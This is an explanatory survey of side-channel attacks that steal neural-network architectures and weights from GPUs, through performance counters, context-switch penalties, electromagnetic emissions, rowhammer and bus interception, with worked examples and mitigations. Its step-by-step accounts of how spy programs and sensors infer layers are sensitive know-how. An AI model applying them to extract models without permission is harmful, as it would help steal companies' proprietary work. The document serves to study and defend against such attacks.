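# Stealing neural networks from GPUs through context-switch timing and electromagnetic leakage

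## What a GPU does when it runs a neural network, and what leaks

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at the same time. GPUs are the usual hardware for training and running neural networks, and both jobs leave physical traces. A large layer keeps the chip busy longer than a small one, some layers move far more data through memory than others, and the chip's current rises and falls with the work. Someone who can time the chip, count events inside it, or pick up its magnetic or radio emissions may therefore learn a good deal about a network without opening the file that holds it.

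A side channel is a by-product of computation, such as running time or radiation, that leaks information. Cryptographers have studied side channels since the 1990s, at first to extract secret keys from smart cards (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*). Since 2018, researchers have also used side channels against neural networks on GPUs. Their goal is model extraction, which means recovering a model's architecture, its weights or both without permission.

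### What there is to steal

A network's architecture is the number, types and order of its layers, together with each layer's hyperparameters, which are the design choices that set the layer's size or shape. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the network learns in training. The architecture and weights together make up the model, so a thief who has only the architecture still needs data and computing time to train the weights.

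Companies nevertheless treat architectures as secrets. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives a commercial reason for this. A good design takes long search and tuning, and a customer who copies it and trains a substitute can stop paying for each query. This reason is weaker when a firm has used a published design.

Knowing a model's architecture is also a security risk because it can help an attacker craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. Crafting one is easy with full access to the model. An attacker without access trains a surrogate model and hopes that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the victim. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues measured how much the match between the two matters, using five well-known image classifiers and a standard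 set of small photographs in ten classes. Against a victim with the ResNet-34 architecture, images crafted on another ResNet-34 succeeded 68% of the time. Images crafted on AlexNet, an older and simpler design, succeeded 25% of the time, and those from a Vision Transformer, which works quite differently, only 10%. Knowing the architecture's family may give an attacker most of the benefit, since images crafted on ResNet-34 succeeded 56% of the time against the much deeper ResNet-101, compared with 58% for images crafted on another ResNet-101.

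An attacker who wants the weights needs the architecture first, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Side-channel methods for recovering weights test guesses about individual multiplications, so the attacker has to know which layer is running and which input is multiplied by which weight.

### A small network in eight steps

Suppose a toy classifier takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. A convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Batch normalisation rescales the maps. ReLU, an activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each two-by-two window, which leaves a quarter of the data. After a second convolution, with its own normalisation and ReLU, a fully connected layer combines all the remaining numbers into ten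 scores, one for each class.

The table counts the work for one picture, assuming the convolutions pad the edges so that their output is the same size as the picture.

| Step | Numbers produced | Multiplications | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16 filters of 3×3 | 16,384 | 442,368 | 432 |
| Batch normalisation | 16,384 | 16,384 | 32 |
| ReLU | 16,384 | 0 | 0 |
| Max pooling, 2×2 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
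| Convolution, 32 filters of 3×3 | 8,192 | 1,179,648 | 4,608 |
| Batch normalisation | 8,192 | 8,192 | 64 |
| ReLU | 8,192 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected, 10 outputs | 10 | 81,920 | 81,920 |

The second convolution does about fourteen times as many multiplications as the fully connected layer but has about an eighteenth as many weights to fetch. The two layers therefore load the chip differently, regardless of how long each takes. Hyperparameters change these counts predictably. Widening the second convolution's filters from 3×3 to 5×5 multiplies the work there by 25/9, or nearly three. Doubling the number of filters doubles the work in both that layer and the fully connected layer, which now receives twice as many numbers. Because each layer's output size must match the next layer's input size, an attacker can rule out any guess in which they don't match.

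### From layers to kernels

Software such as PyTorch turns each step into one or more GPU kernels. A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU across many threads, each thread working on its own piece of the data; in the first convolution, one thread might compute one of the 16,384 outputs. (Confusingly, "kernel size" in machine learning means the width of a filter and has nothing to do with GPU kernels.)

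NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of the guide to its CUDA programming platform, describes how the hardware spreads this work. Threads form blocks, and each block runs on a single streaming multiprocessor, a unit with its own arithmetic circuits, registers and fast memory. A GPU has tens or hundreds of these units. Within a block, threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. Since NVIDIA's Volta generation, the multiprocessors have also contained Tensor Cores, units specialised for multiplying small matrices. Most modern neural-network work uses them.

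Most of the data sits in global memory, a set of DRAM chips attached to the GPU. Each multiprocessor has its own small cache, and all of them share a larger one. A kernel reads its inputs and weights through these caches and writes results for the next kernel to read, so a layer with many weights or large feature maps generates a lot of memory traffic.

Kernels that depend on each other run in order. Pooling cannot start until ReLU has finished, so at each boundary the GPU waits for the last threads of the old kernel, and Maia and colleagues observed that its electrical load drops sharply during the wait. *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads* (Gilman and Walls, 2021) describes both training and inference (running the finished network) as serial sequences of kernels, often thousands long, with run times and resource needs that fluctuate along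 the way. In its measurements, kernels longer than one millisecond took up 57% of the run time when training ResNet-50 and 7% when training ResNet-152. Part of that gap may come from batch size, the number of inputs the network handles together, which was 128 in one case and 64 in the other. A bigger batch uses more of the chip until the whole chip is busy, and beyond that point it makes each kernel last longer. An attacker sees the effects of batch size mixed with those of the network itself.

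Other factors also make it harder to infer a layer from its signal. A small kernel leaves most multiprocessors idle, so halving its work may barely reduce its running time. A library can also compute the same convolution in several ways, such as with one big matrix multiplication or a Fourier transform, and Xiao and colleagues recorded visibly different signals for the two. Some frameworks fuse neighbouring steps, such as an addition and the ReLU after it, into one kernel, which removes the boundary between them.

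For these reasons, attackers usually rely on profiling rather than theory to identify a layer from its signal. Before the attack, they run their own networks on similar hardware, collect labelled traces (recordings of the signal over time), and train a classifier on them.

### Several programs on one GPU

Every program that uses the GPU has a context, which consists of its address space and state on the chip. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a page of its partitioning guide, compares a context to a process on a CPU. When two contexts have work waiting, the GPU by default alternates between them. Each turn is called a time slice and lasted about two milliseconds in Gilman and Walls's tests. The change from one context to the next is called a context switch.

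According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, which documents how the company's GPUs schedule programs, work from different contexts never computes at the same time under this scheme. This mostly isolates memory contents, but a program can still measure how long it waited for its turn. Gilman and Walls also found that the combined demand of two time-sliced programs for registers and memory has to fit on the chip, even though they never compute at the same time, and that one program's memory transfers can slow the other.

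Time slicing wastes capacity whenever a program needs only part of the chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at once, in effect sharing one GPU context. On GPUs older than Volta, all the programs submit work through the context of a single server process. From Volta on, each program has its own address space and submits work directly, while the server manages what they still share. NVIDIA lists memory bandwidth, caches and memory capacity as shared between programs. By default, an MPS server accepts programs from only one Linux user at a time, so another user's program can run alongside them only if an administrator has relaxed that rule.

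Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides one data-centre GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions. Each partition has its own multiprocessors and, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, its own path through the memory system, including its own banks of the large cache and its own memory controllers. NVIDIA introduced MIG with its Ampere generation and also offers it on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. Gilman and Walls could not test MIG because their GeForce RTX 3090, a consumer card, lacked it.

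### Magnetic fields and radio carriers

Current in a wire produces a magnetic field that grows with the current. When a kernel starts, transistors across the GPU begin to switch, which raises the current in the power cable and strengthens the field around it. Both fall in the pause before the next kernel. A coil beside the cable converts the changing field into a voltage that an attacker can record. Maia and colleagues found that this recording depends on the kind of operation and not on the values the GPU is computing, so it helps an attacker recover a network's architecture but is poorly suited to recovering its weights.

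Radio emissions need one more idea. Some parts of a GPU, among them the memory clock and the voltage regulators, oscillate steadily whatever program is running, and each radiates weakly. Such a steady wave is a carrier. The GPU's activity changes the carrier's strength, just as music changes the strength of an AM radio station's wave, and engineers call this amplitude modulation. Xiao and colleagues write it in simplified form as a product:

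$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \cdot s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$$

Here $s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$ is the comparatively slow rise and fall of hardware activity, chiefly memory traffic, as the network runs. If the carrier completes a billion cycles a second and a memory-heavy kernel lasts five milliseconds, the kernel raises the height of about five million consecutive cycles. A receiver that tracks only this height recovers the pattern of memory traffic. Manufacturers spread their clock frequencies over a range to limit interference with other devices, but Xiao and colleagues could still detect the signal from several metres away.

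Distance matters so much because fields weaken faster near a source than far from it. In the near field, the magnetic field of a small loop of current falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of it. In the far field, radio waves carry the signal, and doubling the distance only halves its strength. For a small source, the changeover comes at roughly a sixth of a wavelength. The current in a power cable follows the kernels, changing perhaps thousands of times a second. At 10,000 cycles a second a wavelength is 30 kilometres, so anyone in the same building is deep in the near field, which is why Maia and colleagues put their sensor within millimetres of the cable. At one gigahertz the wavelength is 30 centimetres, and the far field begins about five centimetres from the source. Modulation puts the slow pattern of the layers onto a wave like this, which can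 carry it across a room, though it arrives weaker and with much more noise.

### Two kinds of attacker, three grades of recovery

One kind of attacker runs a spy program on the victim's GPU. The attacker can be far away, for instance using another rented account, but needs permission to run code on that GPU and scheduling that puts both programs on the same chip. The spy program times its own work or reads performance counters, which count hardware events such as memory reads. NVIDIA provides these counters to help developers tune software.

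The other kind of attacker places a sensor near the machine and runs nothing on it. Passwords, access rules and partitions between programs do not stop this attacker, who must instead get close enough for long enough. Assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do also vary a good deal within this group. Maia and colleagues let their attacker submit inputs of known size to the network, whereas Xiao and colleagues assume that theirs only takes measurements and knows neither the input size nor the batch size.

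Claims to have "recovered a model" also describe very different achievements. The easiest is identifying which model from a known list the victim is running. For example, Kim, Lim and colleagues trained a classifier in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* to choose among 20 published image models. If the victim runs a model that isn't on the list, the classifier can only give a wrong answer.

An attacker has to reconstruct an unseen architecture piece by piece, working out each layer and its hyperparameters, because there are too many possible architectures to list. Xiao and colleagues calculate that five layer types in a 100-layer network already allow about $10^{70}$ sequences. An "unseen" architecture here is one that is new to their system as a whole, although every layer type and hyperparameter value in it has appeared before. They acknowledge that the system has trouble with unusual choices, such as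 filters of even width.

Recovering weights is harder still. Researchers mostly use correlation analysis, which finds a secret number by testing which guess best predicts the measured signal over many traces. Qaiss and colleagues consider the results so far much more limited than those for architectures. Earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, either from the shallow layers of small models or by assuming that the attacker already knew the preceding weights.

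### How researchers score an attack

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, but what counts as an answer depends on the task. When a classifier chooses among 20 models, accuracy is the share of traces it assigns to the correct model. For reconstruction, Xiao and colleagues separately measure the share of moments in the trace that are given the correct layer label and the share of hyperparameters that are recovered correctly.

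The F1 score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a classifier's "this is ResNet-50" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of true ResNet-50 traces that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the classifier labels ten traces as ResNet-50 and eight of them are correct, while the test set contains sixteen ResNet-50 traces, precision is 0.8 (8/10), recall is 0.5 (8/16) and F1 is about 0.62. When there are many models to identify, researchers commonly compute F1 for each model and average the scores.

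Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the attacker's sequence of layers into the true one. Dividing it by the length of the true sequence makes results comparable across networks of different depth. The toy network above has eight steps: convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, max pooling, convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, fully connected. If an attack misses only the second batch normalisation, one insertion corrects the sequence, and the normalised distance is 1/8, or 0.125. If that step took up only 1% of the running time, the accuracy per moment would still be 99%. An attack can therefore have high accuracy per moment and still get several layers wrong.

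## Why stealing a model from a GPU was thought impractical

Gao and Zhou (2020) wrote that power and electromagnetic attacks had still rarely targeted modern GPUs, although researchers had studied such attacks on CPUs at length. GPUs probably looked like poor targets. Researchers argued some of the reasons in print and took others for granted. Most of those who wrote about the difficulties were presenting an attack of their own, which gave them some incentive to make the difficulties sound large.

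### Thousands of threads at once

Prime+Probe is a standard way to spy on a CPU program. The spy fills part of a shared cache with its own data, waits while the victim runs, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim pushed the data out, so the victim must have used an address that maps to that part of the cache. If the address depends on a secret key, the spy learns something about the key.

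On a GPU, thousands of threads may be using the same cache, and any of them could have caused a slow read. In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) took NVIDIA's Tesla K40 as a typical chip. Its 15 multiprocessors share a 1.5-megabyte cache, and they judged conventional cache attacks "virtually impossible" on such hardware. They added that branches leak less on a GPU than on a CPU. The threads of a warp execute the same instruction together, so when they need different sides of an if-else, the warp runs both, and the running time does not depend on which side any one thread needed.

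People seem mostly to have assumed that parallelism protects against attacks based on physical measurements. *How Does Strict Parallelism Affect Security?* (Gao, Zhou and Cheng, 2018) describes a general belief that parallel ciphers resist side-channel attacks better because they produce more noise. Suppose every thread adds an independent fluctuation of the same size to the signal. Then 1,000 other threads produce noise with 1,000 times the variance of one, and the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many traces to see the target equally clearly. Collecting that many is still possible if the victim keeps repeating the same computation. The same paper notes that several GPU ciphers had turned out to be vulnerable. *Electro-magnetic Analysis of GPU-based AES Implementation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studied electromagnetic attacks on a GPU version of AES, a widely used cipher, using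 a model of how the leakage from simultaneous threads adds up.

Parallelism does much less to protect a model's architecture. All the threads in a kernel work on the same layer, so an attacker can learn about the layer by measuring their combined effect, without telling them apart. Naghibijouybari and colleagues did this with totals such as the amount of free memory, and called GPU side-channel attacks practical in their paper's subtitle. Maia and colleagues point out that many cores doing the same thing make the swings in current larger, so parallelism may even help an attacker whose sensor is outside the chip.

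### One program at a time

On a CPU, a spy can run on one core while the victim computes on another, but under a GPU's default time slicing, the spy can measure only before and after the victim's two-millisecond slice. Several operations can run in that time. When Gilman and Walls trained ResNet-152, most of the run time went to kernels short enough that at least two could fit in one slice, and a spy would see only their combined effect.

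The spy may also be unable to measure how long it waits for the GPU. According to Kim and colleagues, on NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace chips, introduced in 2022, the GPU clock that a program can read stops during other programs' time slices. Counters that a spy builds from its own running threads pause as well. If the spy loses the GPU for two milliseconds, its clock readings before and after show no gap. Other timing functions in NVIDIA's software do include the wait, so a spy could use those instead.

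In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues wrote that fine-grained spying is hard partly because programs do not truly run at the same time, but they applied this only to some pairs of programs. A graphics program and a CUDA program took turns, whereas two CUDA programs could run side by side if the chip had room. (NVIDIA says that programs with separate contexts can do so only under a sharing mode such as MPS.) The wider idea that taking turns protects the victim looks more like an untested assumption. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still described the security of GPU scheduling as relatively underexplored.

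Time slicing reduces the detail the spy can observe, but the spy can still time its wait and measure the effects the victim leaves on the hardware. Training also repeats the same sequence of kernels thousands of times, which gives the spy many chances to collect hints.

### Weights that steer nothing

Attacks on ciphers often work because the secret changes what the program does. In a simple implementation of the RSA cipher, each 1 in the key triggers an extra multiplication, so the running time depends on the key. A neural network's weights normally have no such effect. Whether a weight is 0.3 or 0.7, the GPU fetches it from the same address and multiplies it with the same instruction in the same time.

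Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues wrote in *DeepSteal* (November 2021) that no effective side channel had yet yielded detailed weights. They attributed this to the lack of distinguishable control flow and data flow in neural networks, and also pointed to the number of weights. Their version of VGG-11, an image classifier, has 1,056 million bits at eight bits per weight. An attacker who recovered 90% of these bits would still be missing 105.6 million, and earlier work had shown that changing a few tens of weights can ruin a network.

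This is the most serious obstacle, but the reasoning about control and data flow applies mainly to spy programs that observe times and addresses. A circuit's current also depends on the bits it is switching, even when the running time does not, and physical attacks on ciphers exploit this. A sensor might therefore recover weights that a timing attack could not, but it would have to pick up much finer detail than Maia and colleagues' power-cable signal provided.

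DeepSteal avoided the problem by attacking the memory that holds the weights. If a program accesses one row of a DRAM chip often enough, it can disturb the neighbouring row and flip bits there, an effect called rowhammer. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. The attacker therefore places its own data next to the victim's weights, hammers the memory, and checks which of its own bits flipped. This reveals some of the victim's bits, and the attacker then trains a substitute network whose weights must match those bits.

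The substitutes for residual networks correctly classified more than 90% of test images in a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker needed a program on the victim's machine, vulnerable memory, knowledge of the architecture, and up to a tenth of the training data. The attack targeted the computer's ordinary DDR3 or DDR4 memory, so it did not show whether computation on a GPU leaks weights.

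### Too many architectures to guess

An attacker with no side channel can guess an architecture, train it on the victim model's outputs, and see how well it imitates the victim. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas explain in *Cache Telepathy* (2018) that this fails for modern networks because training and checking a single candidate can take hours or days, and there are often too many candidates to try. Hu, Liang and colleagues reported in *DeepSniffer* (2020) that searching for a simple seven-layer network took 40 GPU-days, even when the attacker already knew the number and types of the layers. For 100 layers, Xiao and colleagues calculated $10^{70}$ sequences, which is too many to search exhaustively.

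These arguments are sound for an attacker who has to guess the whole network at once. If a trace can be divided into layers, the attacker can identify each layer separately. The choices then add up instead of multiplying, so 100 layers with five possible types each require 500 comparisons instead of $5^{100}$.

The remaining obstacle is that errors accumulate. If an attacker identifies each layer correctly 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 100 layers right is only about 37%. The size of the search space therefore makes a perfect reconstruction of a deep network much harder than a nearly correct one, but it does not rule out a side-channel attack.

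### One layer, several implementations

Cutting a trace into layers is difficult because a library can compute the same kind of layer in several ways and may switch between them partway through a network. Hu and colleagues ran networks with PyTorch and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, and found that two groups of convolutions in a single run of VGG used different GPU kernels. In a 12-layer network that Xiao and colleagues recorded, layers five to eight used Fourier transforms and the other convolutions used matrix multiplication.

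Hu and colleagues found that layers and kernels don't correspond one-to-one, so even counting the layers is hard. An attacker may mistake several kernels of one layer for several layers, or mistake two similar layers for different ones. An observer on the memory bus also underestimates how much data a layer reads, because data that the GPU finds in a cache never crosses the bus.

The researchers had measured this obstacle, but it mainly means an attacker has to do more profiling. The kernels still run in an order that follows the network's design, so a classifier that looks at the whole sequence can use the surrounding layers to identify an ambiguous layer.

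### Getting close enough

Before 2021, electromagnetic attacks on neural networks had mostly targeted small embedded processors. According to Maia and colleagues, these chips emit such weak signals that attackers needed delicate, costly equipment and sometimes had to open the chip's package. The networks also had fewer than 20 layers, and Maia and colleagues considered it unclear whether the methods would work on deep networks. A GPU's stronger signal removes the need to open the chip, but Maia and colleagues still had to place their sensor within millimetres of the power cable.

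A better amplifier alone doesn't solve this, because the near field of a small current loop weakens with the cube of distance. Moving a sensor from five millimetres to half a metre weakens the field by a factor of a million, while the surrounding electrical noise stays as strong as before. Physical attacks of this kind were therefore possible only for someone who could reach inside the computer. This limit applied only to the near field, and nobody had shown that radio emissions, which weaken far more slowly, were useless for such attacks.

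### What other routes had achieved by 2021

By 2021, researchers had recovered architectures by other means, and in one case complete models. None of these attacks showed whether an attacker could do the same merely by sharing a GPU with the victim or standing near it.

Cache Telepathy, by Yan and colleagues, attacked networks running on CPUs. CPU libraries usually compute a layer by multiplying large matrices, which they split into blocks that fit in the cache. The block size is public or easy to work out, so a spy who watches the cache can count the blocks and estimate the size of each matrix, which depends on the layer's hyperparameters.

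The second convolution in the toy network shows how this works. It has 32 filters, each covering a 3×3 window across 16 input maps. The library arranges the filters as a matrix with 32 rows and 144 columns, because $3 \times 3 \times 16 = 144$, and the input as a matrix with 144 rows. A spy who has found the 32 rows knows the number of filters. A spy who also knows that the previous layer produced 16 maps can work out the filter width:

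$$\sqrt{\frac{144}{16}} = 3$$

For VGG running on OpenBLAS, an open-source matrix library, this method reduced the number of possible architectures from more than $10^{35}$ to 16. Yan and colleagues chose CPUs because cloud services mostly used them for inference at the time, while training ran on GPUs. The method doesn't transfer easily to GPUs because it requires fine-grained cache measurements, which a GPU's many threads obscure. Another obstacle, according to Hu and colleagues, is that GPU libraries often don't use plain matrix multiplication for convolutions.

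DeepSniffer did attack a GPU, but its attacker had physical access to the machine. In the more powerful version of the attack, the attacker taps the bus between the GPU and its memory, and also PCIe, which connects the CPU to the GPU. Messages on PCIe mark the start and end of each kernel, and the memory bus shows how much data the kernel reads and writes, and at which addresses. A trained model converts this record into a sequence of layers, and the addresses help work out how the layers connect. Encrypting the data would not stop the attack, since it uses only the addresses and the amount of data transferred.

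Knowing the extracted architecture raised the success rate of adversarial examples from between 14.6% and 25.5% to 75.9%. Hu and colleagues called the extracted architecture complete, but Maia and colleagues objected that DeepSniffer picks layer sizes at random from predetermined sets instead of predicting them precisely. The main limitation is physical access, because someone who rents time on a remote GPU cannot attach a probe to its memory bus.

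The *Hermes* attack recovered the most. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Hermes Attack*, intercepted unencrypted PCIe traffic and rebuilt models as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images. Black Hat Europe's *Hermes Attack* (2020), a summary of the team's talk, describes the intended setting, in which one company licenses a model to another, perhaps for a million dollars a year. The customer wants to avoid future fees, and it runs the model on its own machine, so it has all the physical access it needs.

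Rakin and colleagues called this "essentially an overt channel" rather than a side channel, because the attacker reads the model's contents directly from the traffic. They noted that encrypting the traffic would stop it. Hermes therefore showed that an attacker could steal a complete model on its way to the GPU, but gave no evidence that anyone could infer the weights from the timing, memory activity or electromagnetic radiation of the GPU's own computation.

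## 2018 to 2020: a spy program reads the GPU between context switches

In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested whether an ordinary program could learn about a neural network by running on the same GPU. Their spy program had a normal user's permissions and no hardware probe. It recovered only the size of one layer in a benchmark network. Two years later, a spy program that took turns with its victim on the GPU targeted the layers and hyperparameters of whole networks. Both programs got their information from performance counters.

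### A spy running beside its victim

In the 2018 neural-network experiment, the spy and the victim were both CUDA programs running at the same time through MPS. The attack was intended for cloud servers whose customers share a GPU. Naghibijouybari and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had a program on the victim's GPU and treated getting it there as a separate problem. They acknowledged that the ways clouds share GPUs were still evolving. The attack also requires the operator to have relaxed MPS's default rule of serving one Linux user at a time.

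A program could read only the counters for its own kernels, so the spy could not look up how often the victim missed the cache or wrote to memory. But it could measure how the victim affected the spy's own kernels. Suppose the spy keeps rereading 1,000 blocks of data that fit in the cache. When the spy runs alone, it finds every block there. If the victim's data pushes out 300 of those blocks, the spy's counter records 300 misses.

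The spy kept at least one block of threads on every multiprocessor. Its warps used different parts of the hardware, including the arithmetic units, the caches and global memory, so almost anything the victim did would compete with one of them. The spy ran several hundred kernels in a row, enough to span one of the victim's kernels, and collected a set of counter readings from each of its own.

The victim was a back-propagation program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. Back-propagation is the part of training that works out how each weight should change. The researchers varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons, each holding one input number, and recorded ten traces for every size. If the rest of the network stays the same, the largest input layer has 1,024 times as many weights connecting it to the next layer as the smallest. That should change the memory traffic a great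 deal, and the most useful counters mostly measured memory activity: reads and writes to the memory chips, misses in the large shared cache, and the throughput of the smaller caches. One other useful counter measured how often the spy's warps had to wait before issuing an instruction.

The researchers then reduced each trace to summary statistics, such as its mean, slope and skew, and trained three standard classifiers on them. The best one compared a new trace with the three most similar traces in its training data. Its F1 score, averaged over the different sizes, was 86.6%, with 88.6% precision and 86.3% recall. The weakest had an F1 score of 80.0%.

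These scores measure how well the classifier recognised sizes it had already seen. The researchers repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the traces and tested on the remaining tenth, so the training data would normally have included other runs of the same size as each test trace. They did not test a size between two known ones. The paper gives the range of sizes but not their number, so it is hard to say how far the scores are above chance. If each size was double the last, there were eleven, and a random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

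The results come from a GeForce GTX 745, a modest desktop card. The researchers confirmed the same leaks on a Tesla K40 and a Titan V but did not report accuracy for either. *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020), an announcement from the team's university, UC Riverside, credits the work with "recovering secret machine learning models on GPUs on the cloud". The 2018 experiment supports a much smaller claim, since it recovered only one layer's size, on a desktop card.

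### Taking turns with a web browser

Another experiment in the same paper shows more about time slicing, although its victim was a web browser, a graphics program that took turns with the CUDA spy. When Naghibijouybari and colleagues started a very long CUDA kernel, the graphics program froze until the kernel finished. When they ran many short kernels instead, the two programs alternated as often as once per frame drawn on the screen, so the spy could read its counters after every frame.

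The researchers used this method to identify websites open in Chrome. The spy program filled a small cache for image data that the browser also used, gave up the GPU, and checked its counters when it ran again. The researchers recorded ten visits to the front page of each of 200 popular websites. A classifier trained on the counter readings identified the site with an average precision of 93.0%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Precision was still about 91% with the browser's default settings, under which the GPU does less of the drawing.

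The attack worked even though the GPU never ran the spy and the browser at the same time, which undermined the assumption that running programs one at a time keeps a victim safe from spying. However, a web page is easier to identify than a network's architecture, because the attacker only has to pick it from a list of pages recorded in advance.

A spy could also query the amount of free GPU memory, up to about 16,000 times a second, instead of reading the counters. Each web page produced its own pattern of memory allocations, and this spy identified the same 200 sites with a precision of about 90%. With the browser's default settings, precision fell to 59%. The method probably works less well against neural-network training, because a training program can reserve its memory at the start and keep it, leaving few changes to observe.

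### NVIDIA restricts the counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and understood that the company would let administrators block ordinary users from the performance counters. According to UC Riverside, NVIDIA then issued a security bulletin and a driver patch. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the problem as CVE-2018-6260. The patched drivers let only privileged users read the counters unless an administrator opens them to everyone.

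The researchers had hoped for a gentler remedy, because developers need these counters to tune their programs. They tried limiting how often a program could ask for the amount of free memory and rounding the answer. They tested both limits on 50 websites, where a random guess would be right 2% of the time:

| Limit on the free-memory reading | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|
| Strict limit on queries per second | about 40% |
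| Answers in steps of 8 megabytes | about 7% |
| Answers in steps of 4 megabytes, with a limit on queries | about 4% |

Limiting queries worked poorly on its own, probably because a few precise readings still revealed a lot about the page. The researchers expected similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test this. NVIDIA's restriction instead blocks the counters completely for an unprivileged spy, but it does not restrict the spy's clock or the free-memory reading.

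Cloud companies usually separate customers with virtual machines, each of which behaves like a computer with its own operating system and drivers. Most earlier work on GPU side channels had put the spy and the victim on the same operating system. In 2019, Liu and colleagues put them in separate virtual machines that shared one physical GPU. They reported that the spy could still infer the other user's activity and then steal a deep-learning model. Separating customers' software this way gives limited protection if their work passes through the same caches and memory controllers.

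### What the victim's turn changes

In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues attacked neural-network training with a prototype called MoSConS. It did not need MPS and worked under time slicing, the GPU's default way of sharing, which the 2018 attack on the Rodinia network had avoided.

The attack uses what Wei and colleagues call context-switching penalties, the extra work a program has to do when it gets the GPU back after a context switch. Some of a program's state may survive a switch. Gilman and Walls later saw signs that registers and the multiprocessors' fast working memory stay in place between time slices, perhaps to reduce the overhead of switching. (They tested a card released after *Leaky DNN*, so older GPUs may behave differently.) Cached data is less likely to survive, because the GPU fills the caches with whatever the current program is using. While the victim runs, the victim's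 data replaces some of the spy's. On its next turn, the spy has to fetch the missing data from global memory again, and it can count these extra fetches.

Suppose the spy fills the shared cache with 10,000 blocks of data before its turn ends. The victim then runs a kernel that keeps reusing a small set of weights and displaces 2,000 blocks. When the spy rereads its data, its counter records 2,000 extra reads from memory. A kernel that read through a large feature map might have displaced all 10,000. Kernels that read even more data would produce the same count, which is one reason for the spy to read several counters, such as those for reads, writes and misses in different caches.

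The spy's signal is therefore the set of counter readings around each switch, not the length of the switch. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, makes the attack sound timing-based by saying that the attacker uses "context switch-induced latency artifacts". Restricting the counters would remove the signal that *Leaky DNN* used, but it would not stop a spy that needed only a clock, such as the one researchers demonstrated in 2026.

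### Getting enough readings

The spy gets at most one useful set of readings for each of the victim's turns. To get it, the spy must always have work waiting, or the GPU may let the victim continue without a switch. The spy's kernels must also be short, because a kernel that spanned several of the victim's turns would add their effects into one total that the attacker could not separate.

Operations that finish within the same time slice produce one combined set of readings. They are easier to separate when the victim is training a model, because it repeats its operations for every batch of data and the context switches fall at different points each time.

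Suppose one training iteration needs 31 milliseconds of GPU time, and the victim gets it in two-millisecond slices. In the first iteration, the switches fall after 2, 4, 6 milliseconds and so on, up to 30. The last millisecond shares a slice with the first millisecond of the next iteration, so in the second iteration the switches fall after 1, 3, 5 milliseconds and so on. Together, the two iterations give the spy a switch at every millisecond. Real iterations vary a little in length, which spreads the switches over still more positions but also makes the iterations harder to line up.

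Repetition also lets the attacker correct random mistakes. If the attacker identifies an operation correctly in 80% of iterations, and the mistakes are independent, a majority vote over five iterations is right about 94% of the time. Voting does not fix a mistake that recurs for the same reason every time, as may happen when two kinds of layer leave nearly identical traces in the counters. Inference gives the spy fewer repetitions to observe, especially when the victim handles one request and then stops.

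### From counter readings to an architecture

MoSConS interprets the readings with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are neural networks that process sequences and carry information forward from earlier items. The earlier items help because one set of readings may fit several operations, some of which are much more likely given the operations that came before. For example, a ReLU is more likely to follow a convolution than to follow another ReLU.

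The attacker first divides the recording into training iterations. The GPU may have little to do while the computer prepares the next batch, and during such a pause it displaces less of the spy's data. The same long pattern also restarts after each boundary. Once the attacker knows where the iterations begin, they can compare the same point across many of them.

Next, the attacker labels each stretch of readings with an operation, such as convolution, matrix multiplication, ReLU or pooling, and groups the operations into layers. In the toy network from the first section, a convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU form one group, while a matrix multiplication near the end indicates the fully connected layer. The attacker can check this grouping against back-propagation, which works through the layers in reverse order after the forward pass, so each layer affects the GPU at least twice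 per training iteration. An attacker who misses the second batch normalisation in the forward pass may still find it during back-propagation.

The last step is to infer each layer's hyperparameters, which is easier for large layers. For example, a convolution with 3×3 filters that needs nine milliseconds of GPU time runs across five or six two-millisecond slices. If its running time grows in proportion to its multiplications, 5×5 filters would need 25 milliseconds and run across 13 or 14 slices, so the attacker could tell the two apart by counting slices. If the layer took only 0.3 milliseconds, the same change would increase its time to about 0.8 milliseconds, and both versions would fit within one or two slices. The attacker would then have to rely on the counter values, which mix neighbouring operations together.

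Looking at the whole sequence also helps the attacker separate the effects of batch size from those of the number of filters, because a bigger batch increases the work in nearly every layer, while extra filters mainly affect one layer and the next.

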